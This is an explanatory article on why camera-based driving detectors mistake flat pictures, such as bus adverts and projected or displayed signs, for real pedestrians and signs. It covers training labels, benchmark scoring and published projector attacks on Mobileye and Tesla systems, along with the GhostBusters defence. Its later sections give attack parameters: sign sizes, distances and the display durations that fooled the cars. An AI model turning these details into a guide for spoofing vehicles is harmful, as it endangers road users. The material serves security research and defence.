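# Stereoblindness in object detectors: flat pictures mistaken for real objects in autonomous driving

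## The error and how a camera-based detector sees

Camera-based driving systems find other road users with an object detector, a trained model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Such a detector can report a person where there is only a picture of one. In a well-known case from Sydney, David Jones, an electronics engineer who hosts the EEVBlog video channel, published a video in September 2020 about his Tesla stopping for a bus that carried an advert for the radio presenter Ben Fordham. According to EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020), which relied on a tweet, the car mistook Fordham's picture for a pedestrian about to step out from behind the bus and "kept stopping". Automotive World's *The limits of computer vision are coming into sharp focus* says the picture was on the side of the bus, while B&T's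 *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* says it was on the back. All three accounts rely on the owner's video and none uses records from the car's computer, so the explanation is a plausible inference from how the car behaved.

The error is that a detector reports a depiction of an object as the object itself. A depiction here means any flat picture, whether on paper, painted, shown on a screen or projected. *EyeDAS* (Levy, Nassi and colleagues, 2022), a study from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, named this error the "stereoblindness syndrome", after a human condition, and defined it as the inability to distinguish between 2D and 3D objects. Other work from the same university uses the word "phantom" for a depiction that a driving system treats as real.

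Autopilot, the Tesla function running in Sydney, is a driver-assistance system, which means it can warn, brake or steer while a human remains responsible for the driving. Many such systems use other sensors besides cameras. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects from the echoes of radio waves. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. EFTM attributed the Sydney stops to Tesla's use of cameras instead of lidar. That explanation is incomplete, because Teslas of the period also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, as Levy and colleagues note. EFTM also blamed "facial recognition", probably wrongly, because face recognition matches a face to a name, whereas the car only has to assign the class "person".

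### What goes in and what comes out

The detector receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A photograph of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, and none of them is a measurement of distance.

The detector has to work out from these numbers what the objects are and where they are. *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, outputs a label, a bounding box, and a score for the model's confidence in both. The paper gives an example in which the detector labels a pedestrian at the side of the road as a cyclist, with a score of 0.1185. Developers usually discard every box that scores below a chosen threshold, so a detection this weak would normally not reach the software that controls braking.

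The same paper describes two kinds of detection error, a wrong class and a wrongly sized box. The Sydney bus error is neither, because "person" is a fair description of those pixels and a box can fit Fordham's picture perfectly. The detector describes the image correctly but reports a person who isn't in the street. The confidence score does little to catch this error, because it rates how well the pixels match the class and how well the box fits, and a sharp photograph of a person can score well on both.

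The detector learns this behaviour in training. Developers take a large set of images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named each one. The network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random or come from an earlier task. It uses them to predict boxes for an image. A formula called the loss compares the prediction with the human labels and adds up penalties for wrong classes, badly placed boxes and misplaced confidence. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. This process repeats many times over the whole set. After training, the weights no longer change, and developers install the detector in the car.

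The network learns to use whatever pixel patterns best predict the labels. For a pedestrian, these are the outline of the head and shoulders, the proportions of the limbs and the texture of clothes, all of which appear in a good photograph. Ordinary box labels do not record depth or solidity. If the loss never penalises a box around a poster, training does not teach the network to tell posters from people, so the labellers' treatment of pictures of people matters a great deal.

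### One image, many distances

The geometry of a camera adds a difficulty that better labels cannot remove. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, light from an object passes through a single point and lands on a flat sensor behind it. The object and its image then form two similar triangles, which gives

image height = focal length × object height / distance

or h = f × H / Z. Expressing the focal length f in pixels makes h come out in pixels too, while H and Z are in metres.

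In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall standing 35 m away appears 1,000 × 1.75 / 35 = 50 pixels tall. A 0.5 m picture of a person on a bus 10 m away is also 1,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 50 pixels tall, and so is a 3.5 m figure on a billboard at 70 m. For a given focal length, pixel height depends only on the ratio of real height to distance, H / Z, which is 0.05 in all three cases. Software can estimate distance by assuming a typical height for a pedestrian, but if it assumes 1.75 m, it places the picture on the bus 35 m away instead of 10 m.

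The position of the feet does not necessarily distinguish a picture from a real person standing on the road. Suppose the camera is 1.4 m above a level road and points straight ahead. The real person's feet are 1.4 m below the camera at a distance of 35 m, which places them 40 pixels below the horizon in the image, and the head is 10 pixels above it. If the half-metre picture hangs on the bus with its painted feet 1 m above the road, they are 0.4 m below the camera at a distance of 10 m, which also places them 40 pixels below the horizon. The painted head, at a height of 1.5 m, is again 10 pixels above it. The picture therefore occupies the same rows of the image as the distant pedestrian would.

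A life-size picture is harder still, because there the assumed height is correct. A 1.75 m print at 35 m matches a 1.75 m person at 35 m in size and in distance, and even a perfect range measurement to that one spot would not separate them. (John McDermid of the University of York has told of a driverless car that made an emergency stop for a life-size film advert on a bus, although Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* concedes, against its own headline, that he did not name Waymo, and he gave no date.)

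The figure itself is ambiguous, but a single photograph also shows the bus's windows and wheels, the edge of the advertising panel and the slogan across the presenter's chest. A detector that used this context could tell from one frame that the figure is a picture, much as a person can tell which people in a holiday photo are on posters.

### The human condition and the limits of the analogy

In people, stereoblindness is the inability to see depth by combining the views of the two eyes. Anyone with only one working eye has it, as do some people whose eyes are both healthy but do not work together properly.

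Stereoblind people do not mistake the figures in bus adverts for real people. They lack one source of depth information but have several others, including motion: when they move their heads or walk, near things shift across the view faster than far things. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules of thumb that human vision uses to judge depth from the flat image on the retina: linear perspective, shading, the way near objects cover far ones, and relative size. These rules can fail. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length drawn between converging railway lines seem to differ because the lines suggest that one bar is farther away. A good photograph contains the same cues. The shading on Fordham's face, for example, is the shading of a solid head. Human viewers recognise the advert as a picture mostly from evidence that conflicts with those cues: the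 gloss and seams of the panel, the border that cuts the figure off at the waist, and the knowledge that buses carry adverts.

Most of the detectors that researchers have tested for this error have less information about depth than a one-eyed person, because they read one frame from one camera and so get neither a second view nor any motion. Some commercial driver-assistance systems also have a single camera; Levy and colleagues give the Mobileye 630 PRO as an example. The tested detectors are more like a person who has to judge the street from still photographs, one at a time, and does not know that advertisements exist.

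The analogy fails on context. Yang and colleagues describe convolutional neural networks, the design behind many detectors, as working largely on local patterns, which limits how much of the scene informs a judgement. Vision transformers, a later design, relate every patch of the image to every other from the start. This explanation fits the bus case well enough, but their paper surveys optical illusions and includes no test on billboards or driving scenes. Locality is also a matter of degree, because the deeper layers of a convolutional network cover wide areas of the image. A detector may well have the bus in view and still not use it if training never rewarded doing so.

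The filter that Levy and colleagues built to counter the error uses one camera and compares successive frames, although the name "stereoblindness" can suggest that the fix is a second camera. Their definition also differs from the medical one. They say the detector cannot tell a poster from a pedestrian, whereas a stereoblind person nearly always can.

### Flat, depicted, irrelevant

The phrase "2D object" combines three separate questions: whether the thing is flat or solid, whether it is a depiction or the real thing, and whether it should affect how the car drives. A person on a poster is flat, a depiction, and irrelevant to driving, so it is easy to treat the three questions as one. A road sign is also flat, but it should affect how the car drives.

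| In front of the camera | Flat or solid | Depicted or real | Bearing on the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the kerb | Solid | Real | Yes |
| Person in an advert on a bus | Flat | Depicted | None |
| Stop sign at a junction | Flat | Real | Yes |
| Stop sign in a billboard picture | Flat | Depicted | None |
| Speed limit on an overhead electronic display | Flat | Arguably both | Yes |
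| Traffic lights carried as cargo on a truck | Solid | Real | None as signals |
| The billboard itself | Solid | Real | Only as an obstacle |

A real stop sign is a flat metal plate, so a filter that rejected everything flat would reject signs the car has to obey. Levy and colleagues cite two Tesla incidents as failures to tell 2D from 3D, one involving the bus advert and the other a billboard with a stop sign on it, but that description fits only the advert. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* reported the billboard case, in which Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking in the middle of a road beside a school-bus safety notice. The car was responding to a picture of a stop sign that governed no junction, and flatness did not distinguish that picture from a real sign. This problem does not affect Levy and colleagues' own measurements, because their test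 objects were people, animals and vehicles, for which being flat and being a picture coincide.

The truck carrying traffic lights shows that relevance is a separate question from the other two. In a clip that circulated in 2021, a Tesla drove behind a truck loaded with traffic lights, and its software kept reporting them. The lights were real and solid, so detecting them was correct, but they controlled no traffic. Even a perfect test for flatness would not have screened them out. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* adds that the car never seemed to brake hard for them. An article in the AI Incident Database describes this clip and the stop-sign billboard together, as though they were the same kind of mistake.

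General-purpose models that take both text and images can sometimes judge from the scene whether an object is relevant to driving. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes a scene from the CARLA driving simulator with a stop sign on a billboard. OpenAI's GPT-4o classed the scene as normal on the grounds that the billboard "does not directly impact vehicle operation". That is right for a human driver, but the study lists it among GPT-4o's failure cases, presumably because such a scene can confuse driving software even when it would not confuse a person.

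Some errors that look similar fall outside the definition. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* reported that Tesla's stop-sign feature sometimes slowed the car for a Burger King sign. That sign is a real object that resembles a stop sign, not a picture of one, so the detector made an ordinary classification error.

### An obstacle that is not there, and one that is

In all the cases so far, the system reports an obstacle or a command where there is none. This error is called a false positive, and its likely result is an unneeded stop, with some risk of being hit from behind.

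Pictures can also cause the reverse error, in which the system misses a real obstacle because a picture covers it. Suppose a wall across the road is painted to show the road continuing towards the horizon. The image contains nothing resembling a car or a person for an object detector to draw a box around, and software that estimates distance from a single image may return the depth of the painted scene instead of the distance to the wall. Discussions of stereoblindness in detectors usually leave out this error, although the cause is much the same, since the system responds to the depicted scene instead of the surface it appears on.

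Lowering the confidence threshold lets a detector catch more half-hidden pedestrians but also makes it accept more posters as real. Where a developer sets the threshold depends partly on who can correct a mistake. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey from the years when pedestrian detection was mainly used for driver assistance, observed that a driver can still handle a pedestrian the system misses, whereas detection in an autonomous car "needs to be flawless". That is a strong reason to accept false alarms in a car with nobody at the wheel, but a weaker one in a car like Jones's, where the driver was watching the road and could see that the detected object was an advert.

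## What training labels taught detectors about pictures of people

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University attribute the error to how developers train detectors. They describe a detector as a feature matcher that reports a person wherever the shape, edges and colours resemble those of people in its training images, as those in a photograph of a person do. They add that the training images contained only real objects, with no depictions labelled as such.

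Feature matching is only part of the explanation, because a detector would also learn to match the edge of an advertising panel if doing so lowered its loss. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the claim about labels, which can be checked against the published labelling rules of two pedestrian datasets.

### Posters in the pedestrian datasets

Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, in *CityPersons* (2017), drew new boxes around the people in 5,000 images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. They also asked their labellers to search every image for "fake humans", such as people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections in windows, and to mark these as ignore regions, where detections count neither as right nor as wrong. The dataset has 35,016 people and 13,172 ignore regions. Fewer than 13,172 of the regions must be posters, since they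 also cover statues, mannequins and reflections, and a developer who wanted examples of flat figures would have to sort them from the solid ones by hand.

A year later, *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) used a more informative rule. Labellers marked depictions, such as large posters, and reflections as "a separate object class". They used about 95,500 ignore regions for people under 20 pixels tall, doubtful cases and groups too dense to separate. The dataset has more than 238,200 people in over 47,300 images, recorded from a moving car in 31 European cities, but the paper gives no count of the depictions.

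The Ben-Gurion account is wrong about these two datasets if it means that nobody had labelled the posters, but it is nearly right about the labels used to train the detectors. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the posters out of training, and Braun and colleagues did not use their depiction class when they trained their own detectors.

Open Images, a general dataset of everyday photographs with 600 categories, uses a "depiction" attribute to mark boxes around pictures of objects. Each marked box keeps its object class, so a developer who loads the boxes and classes but not the attributes trains the detector to report a painted person as a person.

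An experiment by Braun and colleagues suggests how much harm such labels can do. They took the 11,000 highest-scoring false detections from a half-trained detector, labeled them as real pedestrians in the training set, and trained a new detector on the result. Its average miss rate (defined below) rose from 9.4% to 12.7%. Adding boxes at random places did far less damage. The miss rate stayed at 9.4% with one random box for every five real ones, and rose only to 9.9% with one for every two. Wrong labels therefore seem to do more harm when they are on things that look like people. Posters were probably among the 11,000 false detections, although the paper does not break them down by type.

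Waymo's driving dataset has camera labels for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and none for depictions. *nuScenes* (2020) has 23 classes, but its detection challenge leaves out several of them, including strollers and wheelchairs. A dataset can therefore contain labels that are not used to train detectors for its challenge, much as happened with the depictions in EuroCity Persons.

### What an ignore region does in training

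Faster R-CNN, the detector that both pedestrian studies relied on most, first lays a dense grid of candidate boxes of various sizes over the image. In training, candidates that overlap a labelled person well enough become positive examples. The algorithm then samples background examples from the rest and computes the loss only on the positive examples and this sample.

The training algorithm does not sample candidates that fall in an ignore region. If a poster of a person is in one, the loss is the same whether the detector scores it 0.95 or 0.05. Every real pedestrian in the training set pushes the weights towards higher scores for heads, shoulders and coats. The same weights process the poster, so its score rises too, with nothing to push it back down.

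The usual penalty for a class is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Suppose it gives a poster a probability of 0.95 of being a person. The label decides what follows:

| Label on the poster | Penalty in training | A detection there, in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.05 | Correct |
| No label | 3.0, if sampled | Error |
| Ignore region | None | Not counted |
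| Depiction, as its own class | At least 3.0, if sampled | Error, under the EuroCity Persons rule |

Oddly, careful labelling can therefore teach the detector less than careless labelling. If labellers overlook a poster, it becomes background, and training sometimes penalizes the detector for reporting it. This must have happened occasionally in CityPersons too, because labellers had to search the whole image for fake people, whereas a software tool showed them each real person in turn, using existing Cityscapes outlines.

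Developers still had a good reason to use ignore regions. On Caltech, an older pedestrian benchmark, these regions mark places where a labeller cannot tell whether a person is present, or cannot separate the people in a group. Labelling these places as background penalizes the detector for finding real people there. When Zhang and colleagues stopped sampling these regions, the miss rate on Caltech fell from 12.70% to 11.37%. Braun and colleagues measured a similar effect on their own data, where the miss rate was 9.4% with ignore regions and 10.9% without them.

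A poster is a different case, because the labeller knows that nobody is there. Putting it in an ignore region discards that knowledge, and the published gains do not show that ignoring posters during training helps. EuroCity Persons did not put posters in ignore regions, so its 1.5-point gain is not evidence about them. In the CityPersons supplement, Zhang and colleagues report that adding ignore regions, including posters, to the training labels lowered the miss rate from 22.54% to 21.31%. But the test also ignored detections on posters. If training on posters as background had made the detector miss a few real pedestrians but stop reporting posters, the test would have counted only the missed pedestrians.

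### What it does to the score

Scoring begins by matching detections to labelled people. A detection counts as correct if its box and a labelled person's box overlap by more than half, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. An unmatched label is a miss, and an unmatched detection is a false positive unless it lies on an ignore region.

Suppose a test set has 120 real pedestrians. Detectors A and B find the same 100 of them, but B also reports 10 people pictured on posters as pedestrians. If the scoring ignores posters, A and B get identical scores: both have a precision (the share of counted detections that are correct) of 100%, and both miss 20 of the 120 pedestrians, or 16.7%. If posters count as errors, B's precision drops to 100/110, or 90.9%, while A's stays at 100%.

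B's miss rate is still 16.7% at this threshold, since the posters do not affect how many real people it finds. Pedestrian benchmarks combine the two kinds of error in the log-average miss rate, the measure used for all the miss rates in this section. To compute it, the scorer adjusts the confidence threshold until the detector makes a set number of false positives per image, then records the miss rate. The scorer does this at nine levels, from one false positive per hundred images to one per image, and takes the geometric mean of the nine miss rates.

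At the strictest level, B is allowed only one false positive across the 100 images. Suppose its second-highest-scoring poster scores higher than 30 of the pedestrians it found. The threshold must then be above that poster's score, which also excludes those 30 pedestrians. B now misses 50 of 120 pedestrians, or 41.7%, while A still misses 16.7%. A few confident mistakes on posters can therefore greatly increase a detector's miss rate under the strict rule, but have no effect on it if the posters are ignore regions.

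Ignore regions can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Towards more reliable evaluation in pedestrian detection by rethinking “ignore regions”* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues describe datasets in which the box for an ignored pedestrian covers only the visible part, whereas detectors predict a box for the full body. For example, a person behind a parked car might have a visible part 40 pixels wide and 30 tall, while the detector correctly predicts a full-body box of 40 by 100. The boxes overlap by 1,200/4,000, or 30%, so the scorer records a false positive for a real person. According to Li and colleagues, the problem gets worse as detectors get better at finding half-hidden people. They propose that the detector also predict a box for the visible part, and that the scorer match this box with the ignore region. This would apply ignore regions more accurately, but the scorer would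 still not count a detection on an ignored poster.

### Posters among the false detections

Braun and colleagues labelled depictions of people separately and counted detections on them as errors, so they could see how often their detector mistook a depiction for a real person. They chose this strict rule "due to application considerations" and noted that others could easily apply a more lenient one to the same labels. *EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the work, kept the strict rule.

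They analysed the version of Faster R-CNN that did best overall, with a log-average miss rate of 8.1% on pedestrians of reasonable size and visibility. They sorted its errors by cause at a threshold that allowed 0.3 false positives per image, and found that it mainly mistook clothes, depictions and reflections for pedestrians. When the threshold allowed six false positives per image, about 60% of the errors were badly placed or duplicate boxes around real people and other labelled areas. When it allowed only one in 250 images, that share fell to about 40%, and depictions and reflections made up a larger part of the rest.

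The growth in that share means that the detector assigns high confidence to posters. A higher threshold removes vague shapes that happened to look like a person but leaves sharp photographs. The combined category does not separate posters from reflections in shop windows, and because the total is shrinking, the category's share can grow without the number of these errors growing. Still, a higher threshold is evidently a poor defence against this error.

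This matters for cars on sale because their systems are set to allow very few false alarms. Braun and colleagues say driver-assistance systems can get by with finding about 90% of pedestrians, provided that false alarms are "essentially zero". Depictions are most prominent among the camera's errors when so few false alarms are allowed.

Some of the high-scoring false positives caused by depictions, reflections and clothes were more than 80 pixels tall, so software that gives less weight to small, apparently distant figures would not remove them all. At a rate of 0.3 false positives per image, about three quarters of the false positives were under 80 pixels tall. In the EuroCity Persons camera, a pedestrian 25 m away is 100 pixels tall, so an 80-pixel figure looks like someone about 31 m away.

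The paper lists several things that help a complete vehicle, including extra sensors and tracking, which follows a detection from frame to frame. Tracking removed up to 37% of false positives in an earlier study that Braun and colleagues cite. It works on accidental shapes, such as a post that briefly lines up with a tree, because these disappear when the car moves. A figure on a poster keeps its shape in every frame, so simple tracking would be more likely to confirm the detection than remove it.

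### Depictions as a class of their own

The obvious remedy is to train the detector with "depiction" as one of its classes, so that training penalizes it for confusing a person with a picture of one. Braun and colleagues proposed this and had the labels to do it, but they did not run the experiment.

The researchers did run a similar experiment with cyclists and other riders. A detector trained only on pedestrians had a miss rate of 9.4% when the scoring ignored detections on riders, and 11.0% when it counted them as errors. After the researchers added riders as a class, the figures were 9.3% and 10.3%, so the gap fell from 1.6 percentage points to 1.0. The dataset has roughly ten pedestrians for every rider, yet the detector found riders almost as reliably as pedestrians, which suggests that a detector can learn a class from relatively few examples.

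This is encouraging, but riders are an easier case. A rider usually has a bicycle or a motorbike underneath, and the detector still confused many riders with pedestrians. A good photograph of a person may look identical to a real person inside the bounding box. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 crops that the detector cannot tell apart, of which 990 show people and 10 show posters. The detector minimizes its average penalty by giving every crop a 0.99 probability of being a person. The depiction labels have then lowered a poster's score only from 1.00 to 0.99, and no sensible threshold would filter it out.

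The evidence that a figure is a poster has to come from outside its bounding box. Suppose the detector learns to use a frame around the figure as a cue, and 90% of the posters have one but only 1% of the real people do, for instance because they are standing in front of a shop window. The framed figures are then 9 posters and about 10 people, so the probability of "person" for a framed figure falls to roughly 0.52. That is a large improvement from a single cue, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report every framed figure as a person. The probability stays this high partly because posters are rare. With 100 posters in the set instead of 10, the same cue would lower it to about 0.1.

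Developers can increase the number of posters that count in training without collecting new ones, for example by hard example mining, in which the algorithm picks the background examples that the detector currently gets most wrong. It is likely to pick posters, unless they are labelled as regions to ignore, but also real pedestrians whom the labellers missed. Braun and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by deleting a quarter of the person boxes from their training set. The miss rate of R-FCN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, rose by 3.0 points with mining and by 1.7 without it. Mining for posters therefore requires a dataset in which nearly every real person has a box.

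Detector design seems to be less of an obstacle, since even convolutional detectors can use an object's surroundings, and the original YOLO used the whole image to predict every box. Braun and colleagues still thought new designs would have to make better use of the whole scene. Zhang and colleagues had already tried giving a detector a map that assigns each pixel to a class, such as road or building. They reported promising gains on small pedestrians, and in principle such a map could also mark the bus around a printed face.

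A detector could also learn the wrong cue. The Ben-Gurion group warned that because projected road signs are brighter than real ones, a single network would rely on brightness and fail when that difference disappeared. They preferred to leave the detector unchanged and add a committee of small networks to check its output. Similarly, a detector trained mostly on bus-shelter posters could treat a glass panel as proof of a picture.

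That mistake would be worse than the one it replaces, since there may be a person behind the glass who is about to step into the road. The EuroCity Persons benchmark would not penalize a detector that stopped reporting people behind glass, because its labellers tagged them separately and its scoring treats them as ignore regions.

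## Projected and displayed objects tested on cars and sign detectors, 2019 to 2021

Makers of driver-assistance systems rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check how the companies label pictures of people and signs. Outsiders can still test a car by putting a picture in front of it and watching how it reacts. A group at Ben-Gurion University began doing this in 2019, first with a unit that only warns the driver and then with a Tesla that can brake by itself.

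### A warning unit that reads projected signs

The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on for ordinary cars, with a camera behind the windscreen and a small display for the driver. It reads speed-limit signs and warns of possible collisions, but does not control the brakes or steering. For *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues installed one in a Renault Captur, projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove towards the screen at about 25 km/h. The unit displayed the projected limits as if the signs were real. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a February 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, describes the same tests.

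The researchers then changed one feature of the sign at a time. Colour made no difference, and the unit recognised even a black-and-white version. It did not recognise the sign when they redrew its outline as a triangle, a star or one of five other shapes. It also missed signs less than 16 cm across, and recognised larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 m away. It detected a sign shown for a tenth of a second but missed shorter flashes, probably because they fell between the camera's frames.

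The daylight test had the most runs, with 20 drives for every hour of the day. The unit accepted some projected signs at every hour, but most reliably in the evening and at night, when there is less light to wash out a weak projector's image. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, the brightest condition was about as bright as noon on a cloudy day, so the tests did not cover full sun.

The researchers projected 21 speed limits that no real sign shows, and the system ignored 15 of them. Of the other six, it read 69, 71 and 88 as 60, 70 and 80, read both 180 and 190 as 110, and displayed 5 as 5. The paper's conclusion that the system does not ignore such signs is therefore too strong. The system used the outline and the digits, which help to tell one sign from another but not a real sign from a picture of one.

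In a traffic demonstration, the group used a drone to project a 90 km/h sign onto a building in a street with a limit of 30, and the unit displayed 90. They filmed a single case and gave no success rate. Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) later found in *bAdvertisement* that the same model accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree, and that it read two numbers in a printed lottery advertisement as limits of 30 and 50 km/h. They had changed a 35 to a 30 for the test, but the 50 was in the original advertisement.

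Mobileye saw no fault in its product. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* repeats the researchers' account that the company told them the system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". The wording may not be Mobileye's own, because Ars Technica summarised the company's position in nearly the same phrases after its reporter listened to a call with senior executives. Mobileye's position on the call was that an input counts as spoofing only if a person could not be expected to recognise it as an attack.

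Mobileye's defence has some merit for the tests on the flat white screen, where a clear projection has the outline and digits of a real sign and a driver might well read it too. It is much weaker for the sign on the tree, which no driver would obey. The consequences were mild in both cases, since the unit could only show a wrong number.

### A Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues next tested the Tesla Model X with two generations of its onboard computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3, and reported the results in *Phantom of the ADAS*, a November 2020 conference paper.

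With permission from the local authorities, the researchers closed a road and projected a picture of a pedestrian onto its surface. The older version of the Tesla drove towards the picture with the cruise control set at 18 mph (29 km/h). Its dashboard showed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). The car also had a forward radar, but the researchers suspect its software overruled the radar as a precaution. Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* adds that most of the pictures projected for the Tesla would not fool a typical human driver.

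The published account describes one drive, backed by a video, and does not give the number of attempts. One drive proves that the car could brake for a projection, but is not enough to estimate how often it would. The car slowed by 4 mph, well short of an emergency stop.

The group tested stop signs more systematically, to find out how long a projected sign had to be visible for the car to detect it. They made 24 videos that ran at 24 frames a second. The sign was visible for one frame in each second of the first video, two frames in the next, and so on up to a full second. It also appeared one frame later in each successive second, so that the result would not depend on when it appeared. The group projected the videos onto a white screen two metres in front of the car and counted how many of the sign's appearances the car detected.

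The car detected every appearance of a sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. Of the 24 videos, those that showed the sign for longer contained fewer appearances, because a longer appearance has fewer possible starting frames within a second. The video with an 11-frame sign contained 14 appearances, and the one with a 24-frame sign contained just one. If each video ran once, the perfect score is based on only 105 appearances, all on the same screen at the same distance.

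The demonstration that attracted the most attention used a 42-inch television, which the researchers stood in the middle of a closed campus road as a stand-in for a digital billboard. They played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in the upper left corner for half a second. This too was one filmed run, in which the newer version of the Model X, driving on Autopilot, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

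A summary on the project's web page says that stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds instead of 500. The 500 milliseconds is almost certainly right, because it fits the 416 milliseconds from the projection test. The web page's figure probably belongs to the Mobileye unit. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises Wired's coverage, gives the shortest effective time as 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye.

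In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of a small moving research robot, a much simpler machine than a commercial car. Over ten trials, they measured an average steering deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.72 when they overwrote the steering command directly. The robot steered with a road-following network, so the result doesn't cover object detectors or commercial cars.

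Threatpost reports that Tesla declined to comment on the findings in detail because some of the tests involved an experimental stop-sign function, which the researchers had enabled by changing the car's configuration. This is a fair objection to treating the television test as evidence of how cars sold at the time behaved, but it does not apply to the projected pedestrian. The objection also became weaker once stop-sign recognition reached owners' cars, such as the Model 3 that kept braking beside Andy Weedman's billboard.

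In October 2020, Tesla gave a broader answer, describing Autopilot as a feature for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel, according to a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people don't actually give the road their full attention while using it. Even an attentive driver, who may be able to override an unneeded stop, would do so only after the car had braked for a picture and the driver behind had to react.

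### Seven detectors and their signs

The tests on cars could not show whether the object detector was at fault, because commercial systems are closed and an outsider sees only the car's display and its driving. So the group also ran seven published road-sign detectors on video of projected signs. Their 2D misclassification rates, the share of depictions each detector reported as real objects, ranged from 81.2% to 99.7%.

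Rates this high are good evidence that the error does not depend on one company's software. The exact figures are less secure because of how the group collected its images. It ran one strong detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, over the video and cropped out every sign the detector found, which left out any projected signs the detector missed. If the seven detectors were tested on the same collection, their rates are somewhat too high, because it had too few of the phantoms that are hardest to detect.

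The lowest acceptance rate for projected signs, 81.2%, is also hard to interpret without a matching figure for real signs. That detector might be better than the others at rejecting projections, or it might miss more signs of every kind on a dark street.

### GhostBusters, a filter in four parts

In 2019 the group had proposed remedies mostly outside the camera software. Road authorities could print a digitally signed code on every sign, or the car could check each sign against a shared map. Either would let the car reject a stop sign in an advertisement, but someone would have to alter the signs or keep the map up to date, and the researchers noted that both methods are vulnerable to false satellite positioning signals.

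GhostBusters, the remedy in the 2020 paper, needs only the camera. Whenever the detector reports a sign, this committee of small networks classifies the sign as real or a phantom. Four convolutional networks each take a different version of the image as input, and a fifth network combines their results. The group's patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), describes the four inputs in detail and gives the results for each part.

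| Part | Input | Typical evidence of a phantom | Share of phantoms caught by this part alone, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A place where signs do not stand | 4.9% |
| Surface | A close crop of the sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through | 79.6% |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel | A glow unlike reflected light | Unclear (misprinted as "0.0.17") |
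| Depth | The movement of each pixel between two frames | A sign that moves with the wall behind it | 15.0% |

The group trained the context network on a separate set of 20,658 crops of road scenes, some with a sign in the middle and some without. They blanked out the centre of each crop, and the network learned to predict from the rest whether a sign had been there. It can therefore flag a sign in the middle of the sky, however realistic the sign looks.

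For the light network, the filter replaces each pixel's three colour values with the largest one. A real sign reflects light from headlamps and street lamps, while a projection adds its own light to the surface it falls on, so the two have different patterns of brightness.

The depth network uses optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each point in the image has moved since the previous frame. The filter turns this into a colour picture in which hue shows the direction and brightness the distance moved. Because near points move further than distant ones, the picture contains some information about depth.

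Each of the four networks ends in a verdict of real or phantom. The combining network uses the numbers from the layer before that verdict instead of counting the verdicts as votes. Those numbers still contain information about how strong the various pieces of evidence were, which matters because at least two of the networks gave different verdicts on 90% of the samples.

The filter is small, with about one million adjustable weights, and takes an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti desktop graphics card. A camera recording 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, so on such hardware the filter could check a few signs in each frame.

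The group trained the light, surface and depth networks on 20,432 images and tested the complete filter on another 5,108. The real signs came from drives through a city at night, and the phantoms from drives past signs projected onto nine different surfaces. With the threshold set so that it rejected no real sign (a real-object pass rate of 100%), GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms. The results count phantoms as positives, so 99.4% is the true positive rate, and a false positive is a real sign wrongly rejected.

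### How well the 99.4% holds up

For comparison, the researchers trained a single network on the same task. They reported that it detected 97.6% of phantoms with no false alarms, but the patent application gives 90.6% under the same condition. The higher figure may be for the ordinary threshold of 0.5, for which the group also reported results. The apparent advantage of the committee of networks depends on which figure is used. If half of the test images were phantoms, GhostBusters would have missed about 15 of them, and the single network would have missed either 61 or 240.

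Surface and depth, two of the four parts, together caught 99.0% of the phantoms, and adding light and context raised this by only 0.4 percentage points. Adding a part sometimes made the result much worse. Surface alone caught 79.6%, but surface and light together caught none. Context and surface together caught 98.6%, but adding light lowered this to 66.7%.

Such jumps occur because a setting with zero false alarms must not reject any real sign, so the threshold has to be above the highest phantom score that any real sign received. If even one real sign out of thousands gets the maximum score, the filter catches no phantoms. The detection rate at this setting depends heavily on the one or two real signs in the test with the highest phantom scores.

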